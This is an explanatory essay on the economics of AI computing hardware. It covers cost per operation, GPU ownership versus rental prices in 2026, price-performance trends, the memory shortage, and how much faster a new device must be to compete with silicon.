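# Whether faster computing hardware is affordable enough to build, and what that means for AI forecasts

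## What a computation costs

Nearly all of today's computers run on silicon chips built with a single transistor technology, CMOS. Engineers have long worked on devices that would be faster, including superconducting circuits, quantum computers and chips that calculate with light. Some of these work in the laboratory and a few are on sale, but silicon still dominates, in large part because it gives buyers more computation for their money. Training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models takes enormous amounts of calculation, so many forecasters have based their predictions about AI on how cheap computation will become.

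A faster device lowers the cost of computing only if it does more useful work per dollar. Suppose a new machine does *k* times as much useful work per hour as the machine it would replace, and costs *c* times as much per hour to own and run. Each calculation then costs *c*/*k* times as much as before. If the new machine is a hundred times as fast but costs a thousand times as much per hour, each calculation costs ten times as much. Realistic values for *k* and *c* are hard to find because manufacturers advertise speeds that buyers seldom reach, and the price of a device is only part of what it costs to use.

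### Speed, energy efficiency and price-performance

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed in operations per second (FLOP/s) depends on how many bits (binary digits) each number takes up, because shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits, while neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, can use 16 or even 8. NVIDIA lists the H100, a data-centre AI chip released in 2022, at 34 trillion FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion with 8-bit numbers, which is more than a hundred times as fast.

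The larger figure also assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Without it, the rates are half as high, about 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8, according to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a specification page from a university computing service. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, compares chips by multiplying the rate by the number of bits, which gives the H100 about 15,800 trillion bit-operations per second at either length. This measure doesn't show whether a particular job can use short numbers.

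All of these are peak rates, the most the circuits could do if they never waited for data. At 16 bits and 700 watts, the H100's maximum draw, the peak rate is about 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule. At $26,000, the price Epoch AI uses for 2025, it is 38 billion FLOP/s per dollar, which is the chip's price-performance. A new device can improve one of these ratios without changing another. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) compared a GPU (a graphics processor, such as the H100) with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. Running all year at Swiss electricity prices, the GPU would use about €380 of electricity and the FPGA about €120. The two would cost the same in total after five years, so the FPGA must cost about €1,300 more to buy, which offsets its savings on electricity over that period.

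A processor's speed can mean how fast its clock runs or how much work it finishes per second. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) compares a conventional processor that does 28 calculations at once, at around 3 billion cycles per second, with a GPU that does 3,584 at once at 1.1 billion. The GPU's clock is slower, but it finishes much more work per second on any job that divides into many independent parts. New technologies often make news for how fast a single switch can flip, but that figure alone does not determine how many FLOP/s a whole machine will deliver.

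### The cost of one operation

Total cost of ownership is everything an owner pays over a machine's life, from the purchase and the building to power, cooling and upkeep. Dividing it by the work the machine does gives the cost per operation:

cost per FLOP = (purchase price ÷ lifetime hours + upkeep per hour + power × electricity price) ÷ (peak rate × utilisation)

The first bracket is in dollars per hour, so the peak rate in the second bracket must be in FLOP per hour, which is 3,600 times the rate per second. Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that real work achieves, and it can be very low for reasons unrelated to arithmetic.

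When a language model answers one user at a time, the chip must read every stored number in the model to produce each piece of text. Each 16-bit number takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the chip performs one FLOP per byte read. The H100's memory supplies 3.35 trillion bytes per second, enough for 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, or about a third of one percent of the chip's peak. A chip with ten times the arithmetic speed but the same memory would therefore answer that user no faster. Utilisation rises when the chip serves a few hundred users in one batch, because it uses each number it reads for all of them. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) warns that throughput per dollar can drop sharply when batches are small or users need quick replies.

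The worked example below is for one H100 in a large training cluster in 2025. Epoch AI's price of $26,000 covers only the card, the module that carries the chip. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimate that a complete server costs about 1.64 times as much as its chips, and that the network between servers multiplies this again by 1.23. That brings the purchase to about $52,400 per chip. The remaining assumptions are these:

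- The hardware runs without a break for five years, or 43,800 hours, and is then worth nothing.
- Upkeep, which here means staff, maintenance, taxes and other running costs apart from electricity, comes to $380 per chip per year. The figure derives from Epoch AI's cost model of a one-gigawatt data centre.
- The chip's 700 watts grow by a factor of 1.53 for the rest of the server and 1.14 for other equipment, ratios that Epoch AI worked out for NVIDIA's newer GB200 systems. Average draw is 75% of the maximum, as Cottier and colleagues assume for GPUs. Cooling and power losses add 14%. The result is 1.04 kilowatts.
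- Electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, a weighted average of American industrial prices in Epoch AI's model.
- Utilisation is 40%. Cottier and colleagues cite 48% for BLOOM, an open language model whose developers used the H100's predecessor, the A100, so 40% is a cautious guess.

| Item | Calculation | Cents per hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100 card | $26,000 ÷ 43,800 hours | 59.4 |
| Rest of server and network | $26,400 ÷ 43,800 hours | 60.3 |
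| Upkeep | $380 ÷ 8,760 hours | 4.3 |
| Electricity | 1.04 kW × 8.34 cents | 8.7 |
| Total | | 132.7 |

The chip performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour (989 trillion × 0.4 × 3,600). At $1.33 an hour, one dollar buys roughly 10¹⁸ floating-point operations (FLOP).

The estimate leaves out the building and the cost of borrowing. In Epoch AI's model, each dollar of server hardware costs 24 cents a year, including interest, compared with 20 cents in the table. At 24 cents, the hourly cost is about $1.57. Market prices suggest this is roughly right. The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* reports that a one-year rental cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025, though demand had pushed the price to $2.35 by March 2026.

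The GPU's lifetime is the least certain assumption. An hour of GPU time costs $2.12 if the GPU lasts three years instead of five, and $1.13 if it lasts six. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argues for one to three years, partly because an unnamed Google architect thought that heat and electrical stress would destroy a heavily used GPU in that time. Records from real clusters suggest that GPUs last longer. The 384 chips that trained BLOOM had one or two failures a week, and Cottier and colleagues calculate that even if every failure had destroyed a chip, the average life would have been 3.7 years. The blogger Sean Goedecke found no evidence that the operators of Summit, an American supercomputer that ran more than 27,000 GPUs from 2018 to 2024, had to buy a second set.

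By 2023, the largest cloud companies were depreciating their computing hardware over six years, according to theCUBE Research. The investor Michael Burry considers such schedules far too long and estimates that big technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Fortune, 2025).

A chip can also become worthless while it still works. According to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, this happens when electricity and cooling cost more than the chip's output sells for. By the table above, an H100 costs about 13 cents an hour to run once its owner has paid for it. In early 2026 it rented for more than $1.70 an hour, far above that running cost, so a five-year life seems reasonable and perhaps a little short.

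### Where the money goes

Electricity makes up under 7% of the total in the table. Cottier and colleagues found a similar pattern across the largest AI models published up to the end of 2023. They counted the value that the hardware lost during each final training run, plus the energy it used, and arrived at these average shares:

| Component | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 44% |
| Rest of the server, including the seller's markup | 29% |
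| Network between servers | 17% |
| Energy | 9% |

At these shares, a chip of equal price and speed that used no electricity would cut the cost of a computation by less than a tenth. The actual saving would be smaller because other parts of the server also use power. By Epoch AI's ratios, GPUs use about 41% of a facility's peak power. Eliminating that use, along with the cooling it requires, would save about 5% of the cost.

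Increasing a chip's usable speed would save much more than lowering its price. If a chip of the same price and power did ten times the work, the owner would need a tenth as many servers, network links and kilowatt-hours for a given job, so every cost in the table would fall together. A free chip of ordinary speed would save at most 44%.

The prospects are narrower still for a new kind of transistor. Epoch AI estimates that memory accounts for 63% of an AI chip's component cost, and the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, for only 13–14%. Making the logic die for free, with nothing else changed, would cut the component cost by about a seventh. The buyer's price would fall by a smaller percentage because it also includes the chip designer's profit.

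A fair objection to this reasoning is that Cottier and colleagues leave out the data-centre building, and much of its cost is equipment for delivering power and removing heat. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt site as $38 billion and attributes 60% of the total cost of ownership to servers. The model's inputs imply that electricity is about 7% of the yearly cost and the facility roughly a fifth, so a machine that needed neither power nor the equipment to supply it would save somewhat more than a quarter. Where the grid can't supply more power, an efficient chip can also be worth more than the electricity it saves, because the owner can run more chips on the same connection. Neither point makes energy savings nearly as valuable as usable speed.

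### Development cost and volume

Designing a chip and preparing a factory to make it is a one-time cost. If development costs *D* dollars and the maker sells *N* units, each sale has to recover *D*/*N* dollars. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that developing a specialised chip, one built for a narrow range of calculations, costs about $80 million on the most advanced manufacturing process of 2018 and $30 million on an older one. Each copy then costs about $50 to make.

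If a million chips of the $30 million design are sold, each costs $80, including $30 for development. If only a thousand are sold, each costs $30,050, including $30,000 for development. A general-purpose processor costs about $100 on Thompson and Spanuth's assumptions. If the specialised chip is ten times as fast at its job, each operation costs about a twelfth as much as on the general-purpose processor at a million units, but thirty times as much at a thousand. The two break even, with the same cost per operation, at about 32,000 units.

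That sum treats the rival as standing still. In practice the incumbent, the technology that a new device has to beat, keeps improving, and Thompson and Spanuth built their model around this. For the price of one specialised chip, a buyer could purchase a series of general-purpose chips, replacing each after four years with a better one. Let *T* be the number of years that the series would last for the same money, and let *r* be ln(1 + λ), where λ is the incumbent's yearly improvement in performance per dollar. The specialised chip breaks even if its speed-up equals

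(e^(*rT*) − 1) ÷ (*rT*)

which is the incumbent's average performance over the period, relative to its performance at the start. A small production run raises the specialised chip's price, which lengthens *T* and gives the incumbent more time to catch up. Thompson and Spanuth solved for the number of chips at two rates of improvement, both taken from American government price statistics.

| Speed-up of the specialised chip | Chips needed, incumbent improving 48% a year (2000–2004) | Chips needed, incumbent improving 8% a year (2008–2013) |
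|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The right-hand column is too favourable to the specialised chip. At 27,000 units the chip costs about $1,160, nearly twelve times as much as its rival, so the model compares it with a series of purchases spread over 46 years and assumes that it works all that time, which is longer than anyone keeps a processor. The middle column is more realistic, since 167,000 units imply a life of about nine years. It is also more relevant to anyone who wants to displace today's AI chips, whose performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

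Rewriting software for a new chip adds to *D*. Thompson and Spanuth assume this costs $11 per line of code, or about $1 million for a program of 100,000 lines and about $500 million for one the size of Microsoft Office. The Cell processor, developed jointly by IBM, Sony and Toshiba, ended three years after its first major use in the PlayStation 3, partly because it was difficult to program.

Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip that handles only neural networks, shows when specialised hardware is worth its cost. In 2013 Google predicted that it would have to double its data-centre capacity if each user used voice search for three minutes a day. Outside experts put the fixed cost of the TPU at tens of millions of dollars. Google had enough work of one kind to spread that cost over many chips, and judged that avoiding the new data centres justified it. A laboratory that needed only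 fifty chips for an unusual calculation could not have justified the same cost, however large the speed-up.

### Cost-effective and affordable

A buyer may be unable to afford a machine even if its cost per operation is low. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware on which OpenAI trained its GPT-4 model cost $800 million to acquire. The training run used up only about $40 million of hardware value and electricity, because the chips remained available for other work afterwards. The $40 million figure is the right one for judging whether the computation was worth its price, but only an organisation that could raise $800 million, or had a partner that had already spent it, could have attempted the run.

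Cheaper computation helps rich and poor buyers alike, so it does not close the gap between them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes hardware price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys, from algorithmic efficiency, how good a model those operations can produce. An improvement in either has an access effect, which brings a given result within reach of smaller budgets, and a performance effect, which lets every budget achieve more. If the price of a FLOP halves, a laboratory with $10 million can do what used to take $20 million, and a company with $1 billion can do what used to take $2 billion. The largest developers have also raised their spending. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the cost of training the biggest models has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016.

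Renting makes computing hardware more affordable for the user, but some company has to buy the hardware first. Renting 10,000 H100s for 90 days at $1.70 an hour each costs about $37 million. Buying them with their servers and network costs about $520 million at the prices in the worked example.

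## AI chips from 2016 to 2026: more computation per dollar, then rising rents

AI chips delivered much more computation per dollar in 2025 than in 2016. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA's GB300, which began selling in quantity in 2025, has roughly 200 times the peak performance of the company's P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much computation, an improvement of about 49% a year over nine years.

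In 2026 rents for existing chips rose instead of falling, and for some chip models they more than tripled. Falling hardware costs raise the standard that a company developing a faster device has to meet, while high rents make buyers more willing to pay for an alternative.

### How Epoch AI measured the improvement

A comparison of two chips shows what the best hardware could do, but most buyers at any moment are buying something else. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate therefore covers 24 AI chips and weights them by sales. For each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025, it adds up the performance of all the chips sold and divides by what buyers paid:

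performance per dollar = Σ (performance of each chip × units sold) ÷ Σ (price of each chip × units sold)

Performance means peak bit-operations per second, and prices are in constant 2025 dollars. Each chip's weight in the result is its share of spending in that quarter.

The average rose from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar at the start of 2023 to about 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. An exponential curve fitted to the twelve quarters grows by 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), which means performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. With so few data points, the estimate depends on the method. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a 2.5-fold rise in two and three-quarter years, or about 40% a year. The fitted curve is steeper because it starts well below the actual figure for early 2023.

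The improvement came in a burst. The averages and shares below are calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly figures, on a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1. Blackwell is the NVIDIA generation that includes the GB200 and GB300.

| Quarter | H100/H200 share of spending | Blackwell share of spending | Average performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 48% | 0% | 0.9 |
| Spring 2024 | 70% | 0% | 1.0 |
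| Late 2024 | 51% | 20% | 1.3 |
| Spring 2025 | 14% | 60% | 2.0 |
| Late 2025 | 1% | 79% | 2.3 |

Until mid-2024, performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year. Most of the money went to the H100, which at the end of 2023 gave about 26% more computation per dollar than the older A100. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. By the end of 2025, the GB200 gave 1.76 times as much computation per dollar as the H100, and the GB300 gave 2.33 times as much.

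Trade policy also affected average computation per dollar. In the third quarter of 2024, about a tenth of spending went to the H20, a chip that NVIDIA had weakened to comply with American export limits on China. The H20 delivered about a third as much computation per dollar as the H100. Without it, the average for that quarter would have been about 8% higher. Sales of the H20 had all but stopped by the end of 2025, which raised the average without any improvement in technology.

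Epoch AI uses peak rates, so its estimate leaves out utilisation, software and the speed of the network between chips. It also uses the price of the card alone, which made up 45% of the hourly cost in the worked example for the H100. Most chips have a single price throughout the series, although real prices vary with the customer and order size.

Comparing Google's and Amazon's figures with NVIDIA's requires care. Google's TPU v6e reaches 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, about two and a half times the average at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas the price of an NVIDIA chip includes NVIDIA's profit. An outside customer renting a TPU would also pay Google's margin, so part of the TPU's apparent advantage comes from the different ways the chips are priced.

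Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, still gives 49% a year. The underlying sales data stop at the end of 2025, so this figure does not reflect chip prices during the shortages of 2026.

### Why other measures give slower growth

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also uses an Epoch AI dataset, but it counts only 32-bit arithmetic. That was a sensible standard when developers trained most neural networks with 32-bit numbers. Since then, chip designers have put much of their effort into faster circuits for 16-, 8- and 4-bit numbers. The series leaves out most of that improvement, so it understates recent gains for developers who train models with shorter numbers. It is still useful for comparing today's chips with much older ones.

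Inflation makes a smaller difference. Without adjusting for it, Epoch AI's own growth rate drops from 49% to 45%. A series that records each chip once, at its launch price, would also miss later price cuts. Epoch AI estimates that the H100's price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Together with inflation, the price cut raised the H100's performance per dollar by about a quarter with no change to the chip.

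### Which gains can happen again

Price-performance is the product of two ratios:

FLOP/s per dollar = transistors per dollar × FLOP/s per transistor

Manufacturing costs and the seller's profit determine how many transistors a dollar buys, and the chip's design determines how much arithmetic each transistor contributes. For example, NVIDIA's H100 performs about seven times as many bit-operations per second with 16-bit numbers as with 64-bit numbers, because NVIDIA gave most of the arithmetic circuitry to matrix units that work on short numbers.

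A matrix unit multiplies whole blocks of numbers in response to one instruction. An ordinary processor fetches and decodes instructions for much smaller pieces of work, which can take more circuitry and energy than the arithmetic itself. Sharing one instruction among hundreds of multiplications removes most of this overhead. Designers can get this gain only once, because little overhead remains afterward.

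The gain from using shorter numbers is also limited. Each halving of length lets a chip do about twice as many operations, so going from 32 bits to 4 gives roughly a factor of eight. Only two more halvings are possible before numbers are 1 bit long, and a model may lose accuracy well before then. Epoch AI's measure excludes most of this gain because it counts bit-operations. A developer who switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers therefore got a one-time doubling on top of the 49% a year.

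Smaller transistors have been the main repeatable source of improvement, although they are no longer sure to be cheaper. New arrangements of memory and networking can also bring repeated improvements, but not on a fixed schedule. Sellers can keep cutting prices only until their profit is gone.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, expected hardware to improve at most about a hundredfold within 15 years, mostly through chip design. Sanders had researched possible successors to the silicon transistor as a physicist and saw no real one. A hundredfold gain in 15 years is 36% a year, which matches the bottom of Epoch AI's confidence interval. At 49% a year, the same gain would take under 12 years. Three years of data is too little to show which rate will last, especially when a single generation of chips accounts for most of the growth.

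### Rents in 2026

Many AI companies rent their chips by the hour. *The Great GPU Shortage*, an article by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that in late 2025 most observers expected rents to fall steeply as better chips came out. By spring 2026 customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, and some tenants were subletting parts of the clusters of linked servers they had rented. SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage to demand for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and to a surge in inference, which means running trained models.

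The rent for NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell chip, rose fastest. It went from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later, according to an index from Ornn, which tracks completed rentals. The venture investor Tunguz noticed that such jumps tended to coincide with the release of major AI models. This is weak evidence that the releases caused the jumps, because developers release models so often that many jumps would fall near a release by chance.

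The hourly price of renting a GPU depends on how many chips a customer wants, for how long and when, according to *Charts of the Week*, a newsletter from the investment firm a16z. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared two measures for the H100. An index of completed rentals from neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in GPUs, stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was 29% higher, at $3.53. The gap is unsurprising. The index gives more weight to large rentals, and large customers can usually negotiate a discount. The advertised rates are for on-demand use, which tends to cost more because the customer can leave at any time. EconoTimes warns against comparing the two figures directly.

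*B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives "implied" prices, meaning estimates inferred from market data. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, presents two indexes for the B200, one from Ornn and one from SemiAnalysis.

| Chip and measure | Date | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | October 2025 | 1.70 |
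| H100, one-year contract | March 2026 | 2.35 |
| H100, completed neocloud rentals | Mid-October 2026 | 2.74 |
| H100, median advertised rate | Mid-October 2026 | 3.53 |
| H100, implied price | 28 November 2026 | 2.95 |
| B200, Ornn index | Early March 2026 | 2.31 |
| B200, Ornn index | Early September 2026 | 6.38 |
| B200, Ornn index | Early December 2026 | 8.92 |
| B200, SemiAnalysis index | Early September 2026 | 5.52 |
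| B200, SemiAnalysis index | Early December 2026 | 6.62 |

All the measures show rents rising, though they give different price levels. One-year contracts for the H100 rose 38% in five months. Excluding advertised rates, the autumn figures are 60% to 75% above the October 2025 contract price, though some of that difference may come from comparing short rentals with longer ones. For the B200, Ornn shows a 40% rise in three months and SemiAnalysis 20%.

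Contract length makes an even larger difference. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared contracts by yearly revenue per megawatt of data-centre capacity:

| Length of commitment | Revenue per megawatt per year |
|---|---|
| Three to six months | About $40 million |
| Three years | Over $20 million |
| Five years | $9.7 million to $18.7 million |

Building the capacity costs $8.6 million to $11.4 million per megawatt per year, spread over five years. A short contract at 2026 prices brings in about four times that, while the cheapest five-year contract barely covers it. Owners who accept so much less for a long commitment probably expect rents to fall, or need guaranteed income to borrow against. Some of the gap may also be due to when the contracts were signed, because the spot price changed so much within a year.

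### The rent cuts of November

In late November, SemiAnalysis told clients it saw signs of a wider cooldown in the prices of NVIDIA's chips. Its main example was SpaceX, which rents out chips from its data centres. SpaceX had cut its rate for small Blackwell clusters by 20% to 35%, from about $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12 (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). The AI developer Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips. SpaceX was offering those for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, below the market rate of $6.53.

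News outlets in several countries repeated these figures, but their accounts trace back to the same SemiAnalysis note, so they add little confirmation. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, confirmed part of the story. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), Musk said that deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, while some tightly connected clusters had become much more expensive, and that SpaceX's average rent per GPU was rising. Musk has an interest in reassuring investors, but his account is compatible with SemiAnalysis's, which described small clusters. Small customers had been paying extra because chips were scarce. That surcharge had gone, and their new price was close to what large customers such as Anthropic and Google already paid.

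On Ornn's separate index, rents fell from their autumn peaks by 8.8% for the B200, 16% for the H200 and 24% for the newer B300. These figures come from *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a repost of a report by the Chinese news agency Cailianshe. Even after its fall, the B200 rented for $9.07, almost four times its price in early March. In the week to 28 November, the prices that EconoTimes follows rose for the B200 and H200 and fell again for the B300.

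New American rules probably contributed to the dip. They stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, so some of that capacity came back on the market. An Ornn manager called the dip a one-time fall, and the head of research at Silicon Data, another price tracker, saw no effect on demand. But *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, from the technology news site The Information, describes a "sudden overhang of supply". Brokers also told The Information that some AI start-ups had committed to more servers than they needed (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). Some sellers were under pressure by early December, but average rents had lost only a small part of the year's increase.

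### The memory shortage

An AI chip needs a large amount of fast memory close to its arithmetic circuits, so it uses high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked DRAM chips. Phones and personal computers also use DRAM as their working memory, so AI companies and phone makers compete for the same manufacturers' output. According to *Charts of the Week*, by March 2026 contract prices for DRAM had more than tripled in a year, and prices for NAND, the memory that stores files, had about doubled.

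Epoch AI estimates that memory makes up 63% of an AI chip's component cost. If nothing else changed, the components would cost 1.63 times as much if memory doubled in price, and 2.26 times as much if it tripled. AI chip makers often buy memory under long agreements, so their costs may not follow the DRAM market this closely. If they passed on only the extra dollars, the price of a finished chip would also rise by a smaller percentage than the component cost. Even so, an increase of this size could cancel a year or more of improvement in chip design.

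Higher memory prices also raise the value of chips already in use, because their owners bought the memory at the old price. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. In late November it rented for $6.88 an hour, compared with $2.95 for the H100. Contract terms may explain some of the gap, but customers evidently pay a lot for memory.

### Why rents can rise while costs fall

The cost of providing computation depends on chips, buildings and electricity, while the rent depends on how much capacity exists and how much customers will pay for it. In the worked example, an H100 costs $1.33 an hour to own and run, or $1.57 with interest. At a rent of $1.70, the owner earns 13 cents an hour after all these costs, including interest. At $2.95, the owner earns $1.38 an hour, even though the chip's cost and speed haven't changed.

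People renting the chip, by contrast, now get less computation per dollar. At 40% utilisation, a dollar bought about 8.4 × 10¹⁷ floating-point operations when the rent was $1.70 an hour, and it buys about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ at $2.95. Switching to a newer chip doesn't necessarily help. In late November the B200 cost 3.2 times as much to rent as the H100, so it was better value only for work it did more than 3.2 times as fast.

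Rents rose even though supply was growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, spending must be growing by about 68% a year. Demand grew faster than supply, and suppliers could not respond immediately because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

Older chips have also stayed useful for longer than sceptics expected. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* attributes this partly to open-weight models. The cheapest suitable open-weight model costs about a fifth as much per task as a closed model of similar ability. A company that runs such a model on rented chips can produce a million tokens (fragments of text) for $0.12 to $0.35 if the chips are always busy. At 25% of full use, the same tokens would cost four times as much.

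High rents encourage new supply. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would grow from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. If demand grows more slowly than that, rents should fall back towards the cost of ownership.

There are some signs of slower demand. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that AI use has surged but spending on it has slowed sharply, because cheap open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic have lowered token prices. According to Parekh, B200 rents rose by 48% between late August and late November, while Anthropic's token prices fell by 49%. A company facing both changes would have to produce about 2.9 times as many tokens per chip-hour to keep the same ratio of revenue to rent. Better software can provide some of that increase, but if it doesn't provide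 enough, the company earns less and will eventually rent fewer chips or refuse to pay as much for them.

### What a challenger has to beat

If the incumbent's performance per dollar improves by a fraction *g* each year and a new device is *t* years from market, the device's advantage over today's chips must be at least

(1 + *g*)^*t*

If chips' useful computation per dollar grows 49% a year, a device that reaches the market in eight years must deliver about 24 times today's level (1.49⁸) to break even. If the device costs three times as much per hour to own and run as a chip does today, it must be about 73 times as fast.

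| Incumbent's improvement per year | Device ready in 3 years | In 5 years | In 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 36% | 2.5 times | 4.7 times | 12 times |
| 49% | 3.3 times | 7.3 times | 24 times |
| 66% | 4.6 times | 13 times | 58 times |

The 8% row uses Thompson and Spanuth's rate for general-purpose processors from 2008 to 2013, and the other rows use Epoch AI's estimate and the two ends of its confidence interval. A project that looks hopeless at 49% can look sensible at 8%. Delays also raise the required advantage, which at 49% goes from 24 to 54 if the eight-year project takes ten years.

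These figures may be too low for the largest buyers. Google can already make TPUs for itself at about two and a half times the average performance per dollar. If Google's chips improved at the same 49% a year, a device would need about 62 times today's average performance per dollar to match them in eight years. NVIDIA's profit margin is high, so it could also lower its prices if a rival threatened its sales.

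The high rents of 2026 would help a company that had a competing device ready now. With an H100 renting for $2.95 an hour, the company could charge nearly twice what the same computation costs an H100's owner and still undercut the rental market. But rents may no longer be that high when a device that is now eight years from market goes on sale. And if that device needs the same high-bandwidth memory as its rivals, a memory shortage would raise its costs too.

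## Smaller transistors: expensive factories and the price of a transistor

For half a century, chipmakers made computation cheaper mainly by shrinking transistors to fit more on each piece of silicon. The machines that print today's smallest transistors cost $200 million to $400 million each, and engineers needed more than thirty years to take the technology from first experiments to volume production. Chipmakers have still bought hundreds of these machines, because a busy factory spreads each machine's price over millions of exposures. But shrinking has become so expensive that a transistor on the newest chips may cost more than one on the previous generation.

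### Moore's argument about cost

Moore's law comes from a claim about cost in Gordon Moore's *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), though people usually quote it as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components to a simple chip adds little to the cost of the silicon and the package, so the cost per component falls. As the chip gets more complicated, yield (the share of chips that work) drops because a single fault can ruin the whole chip, and the cost per component rises again.

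A simple model, not Moore's own, shows where the minimum lies. If a chip costs *C* to make and each of its *n* components has a small chance *d* of being faulty, the cost per working component is

*C* ÷ (*n* × (1 − *d*)^*n*)

which is lowest when *n* is about 1/*d*. A fault rate of 2% gives 50 components, Moore's figure for 1965. Halving the fault rate doubles the best size and halves the cost per component.

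Moore expected the cost per component to be lowest on chips with about 1,000 components by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much as when he wrote, and on chips with 65,000 by 1975. He thought such large chips would be worth building if a maker could spread the engineering cost over several identical items or find cheaper ways to design the chips.

### Working out the price of a transistor

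A factory makes chips on wafers, discs of silicon that are now 300 mm across, and cuts them apart at the end. Each generation of the manufacturing process is a node. Names such as "5 nm" are labels that no longer match any particular dimension on the chip. The price of one transistor is

wafer price ÷ (transistors per wafer × yield)

If a new node doubles the number of transistors per wafer and the wafer costs 40% more, each transistor costs 0.7 times as much as before (1.4 ÷ 2). Engineers often treat 0.7 as the historical norm for one generation.

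Saif Khan and Alexander Mann published a much-quoted estimate of wafer prices in *AI Chips* (2020), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They modelled TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs) that produces nearly all leading AI chips. TechSpot's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs 17000* reproduces the figures below, which are for a large chip with the same number of transistors at every node. Dividing the wafer price by the chip price gives the number of chips per wafer.

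| Node | Volume production began | Wafer price in 2020 | Chips per wafer | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | 2015 | $3,984 | 12 | $331 |
| 10 nm | 2017 | $5,992 | 22 | $274 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | $9,346 | 40 | $233 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | $16,988 | 71 | $238 |

Between 7 nm and 5 nm, the price of a wafer rose 82% and the number of chips per wafer rose 78%, so each transistor cost about 2% more. At the old rate, with each generation's price 0.7 times the previous one, the chip's price would have fallen to $163.

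Yield, the share of chips that work, can matter as much as the wafer price. If defects occur at random, averaging 0.1 per square centimetre, about 90% of phone chips of one square centimetre will work, but only 45% of AI chips of eight square centimetres. Each working transistor on the AI chip then costs about twice as much as one on the phone chip. Designers recover part of this loss by switching off faulty sections and selling the rest of the chip.

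Whether a transistor costs more at 2 nm than at 3 nm depends on which wafer prices are right. In late 2025 the market research firm TrendForce compared two reports. In the first, a 3 nm wafer cost about $20,000 and a 2 nm wafer $30,000 or more. In the second, a 3 nm wafer cost $25,000 to $27,000 and a 2 nm wafer roughly $30,000. TSMC advertises its 2 nm process as at least 15% denser than its main 3 nm process. A 2 nm transistor would therefore cost 30% more than a 3 nm one at the first report's prices, and between 3% less and 4% more at the second's.

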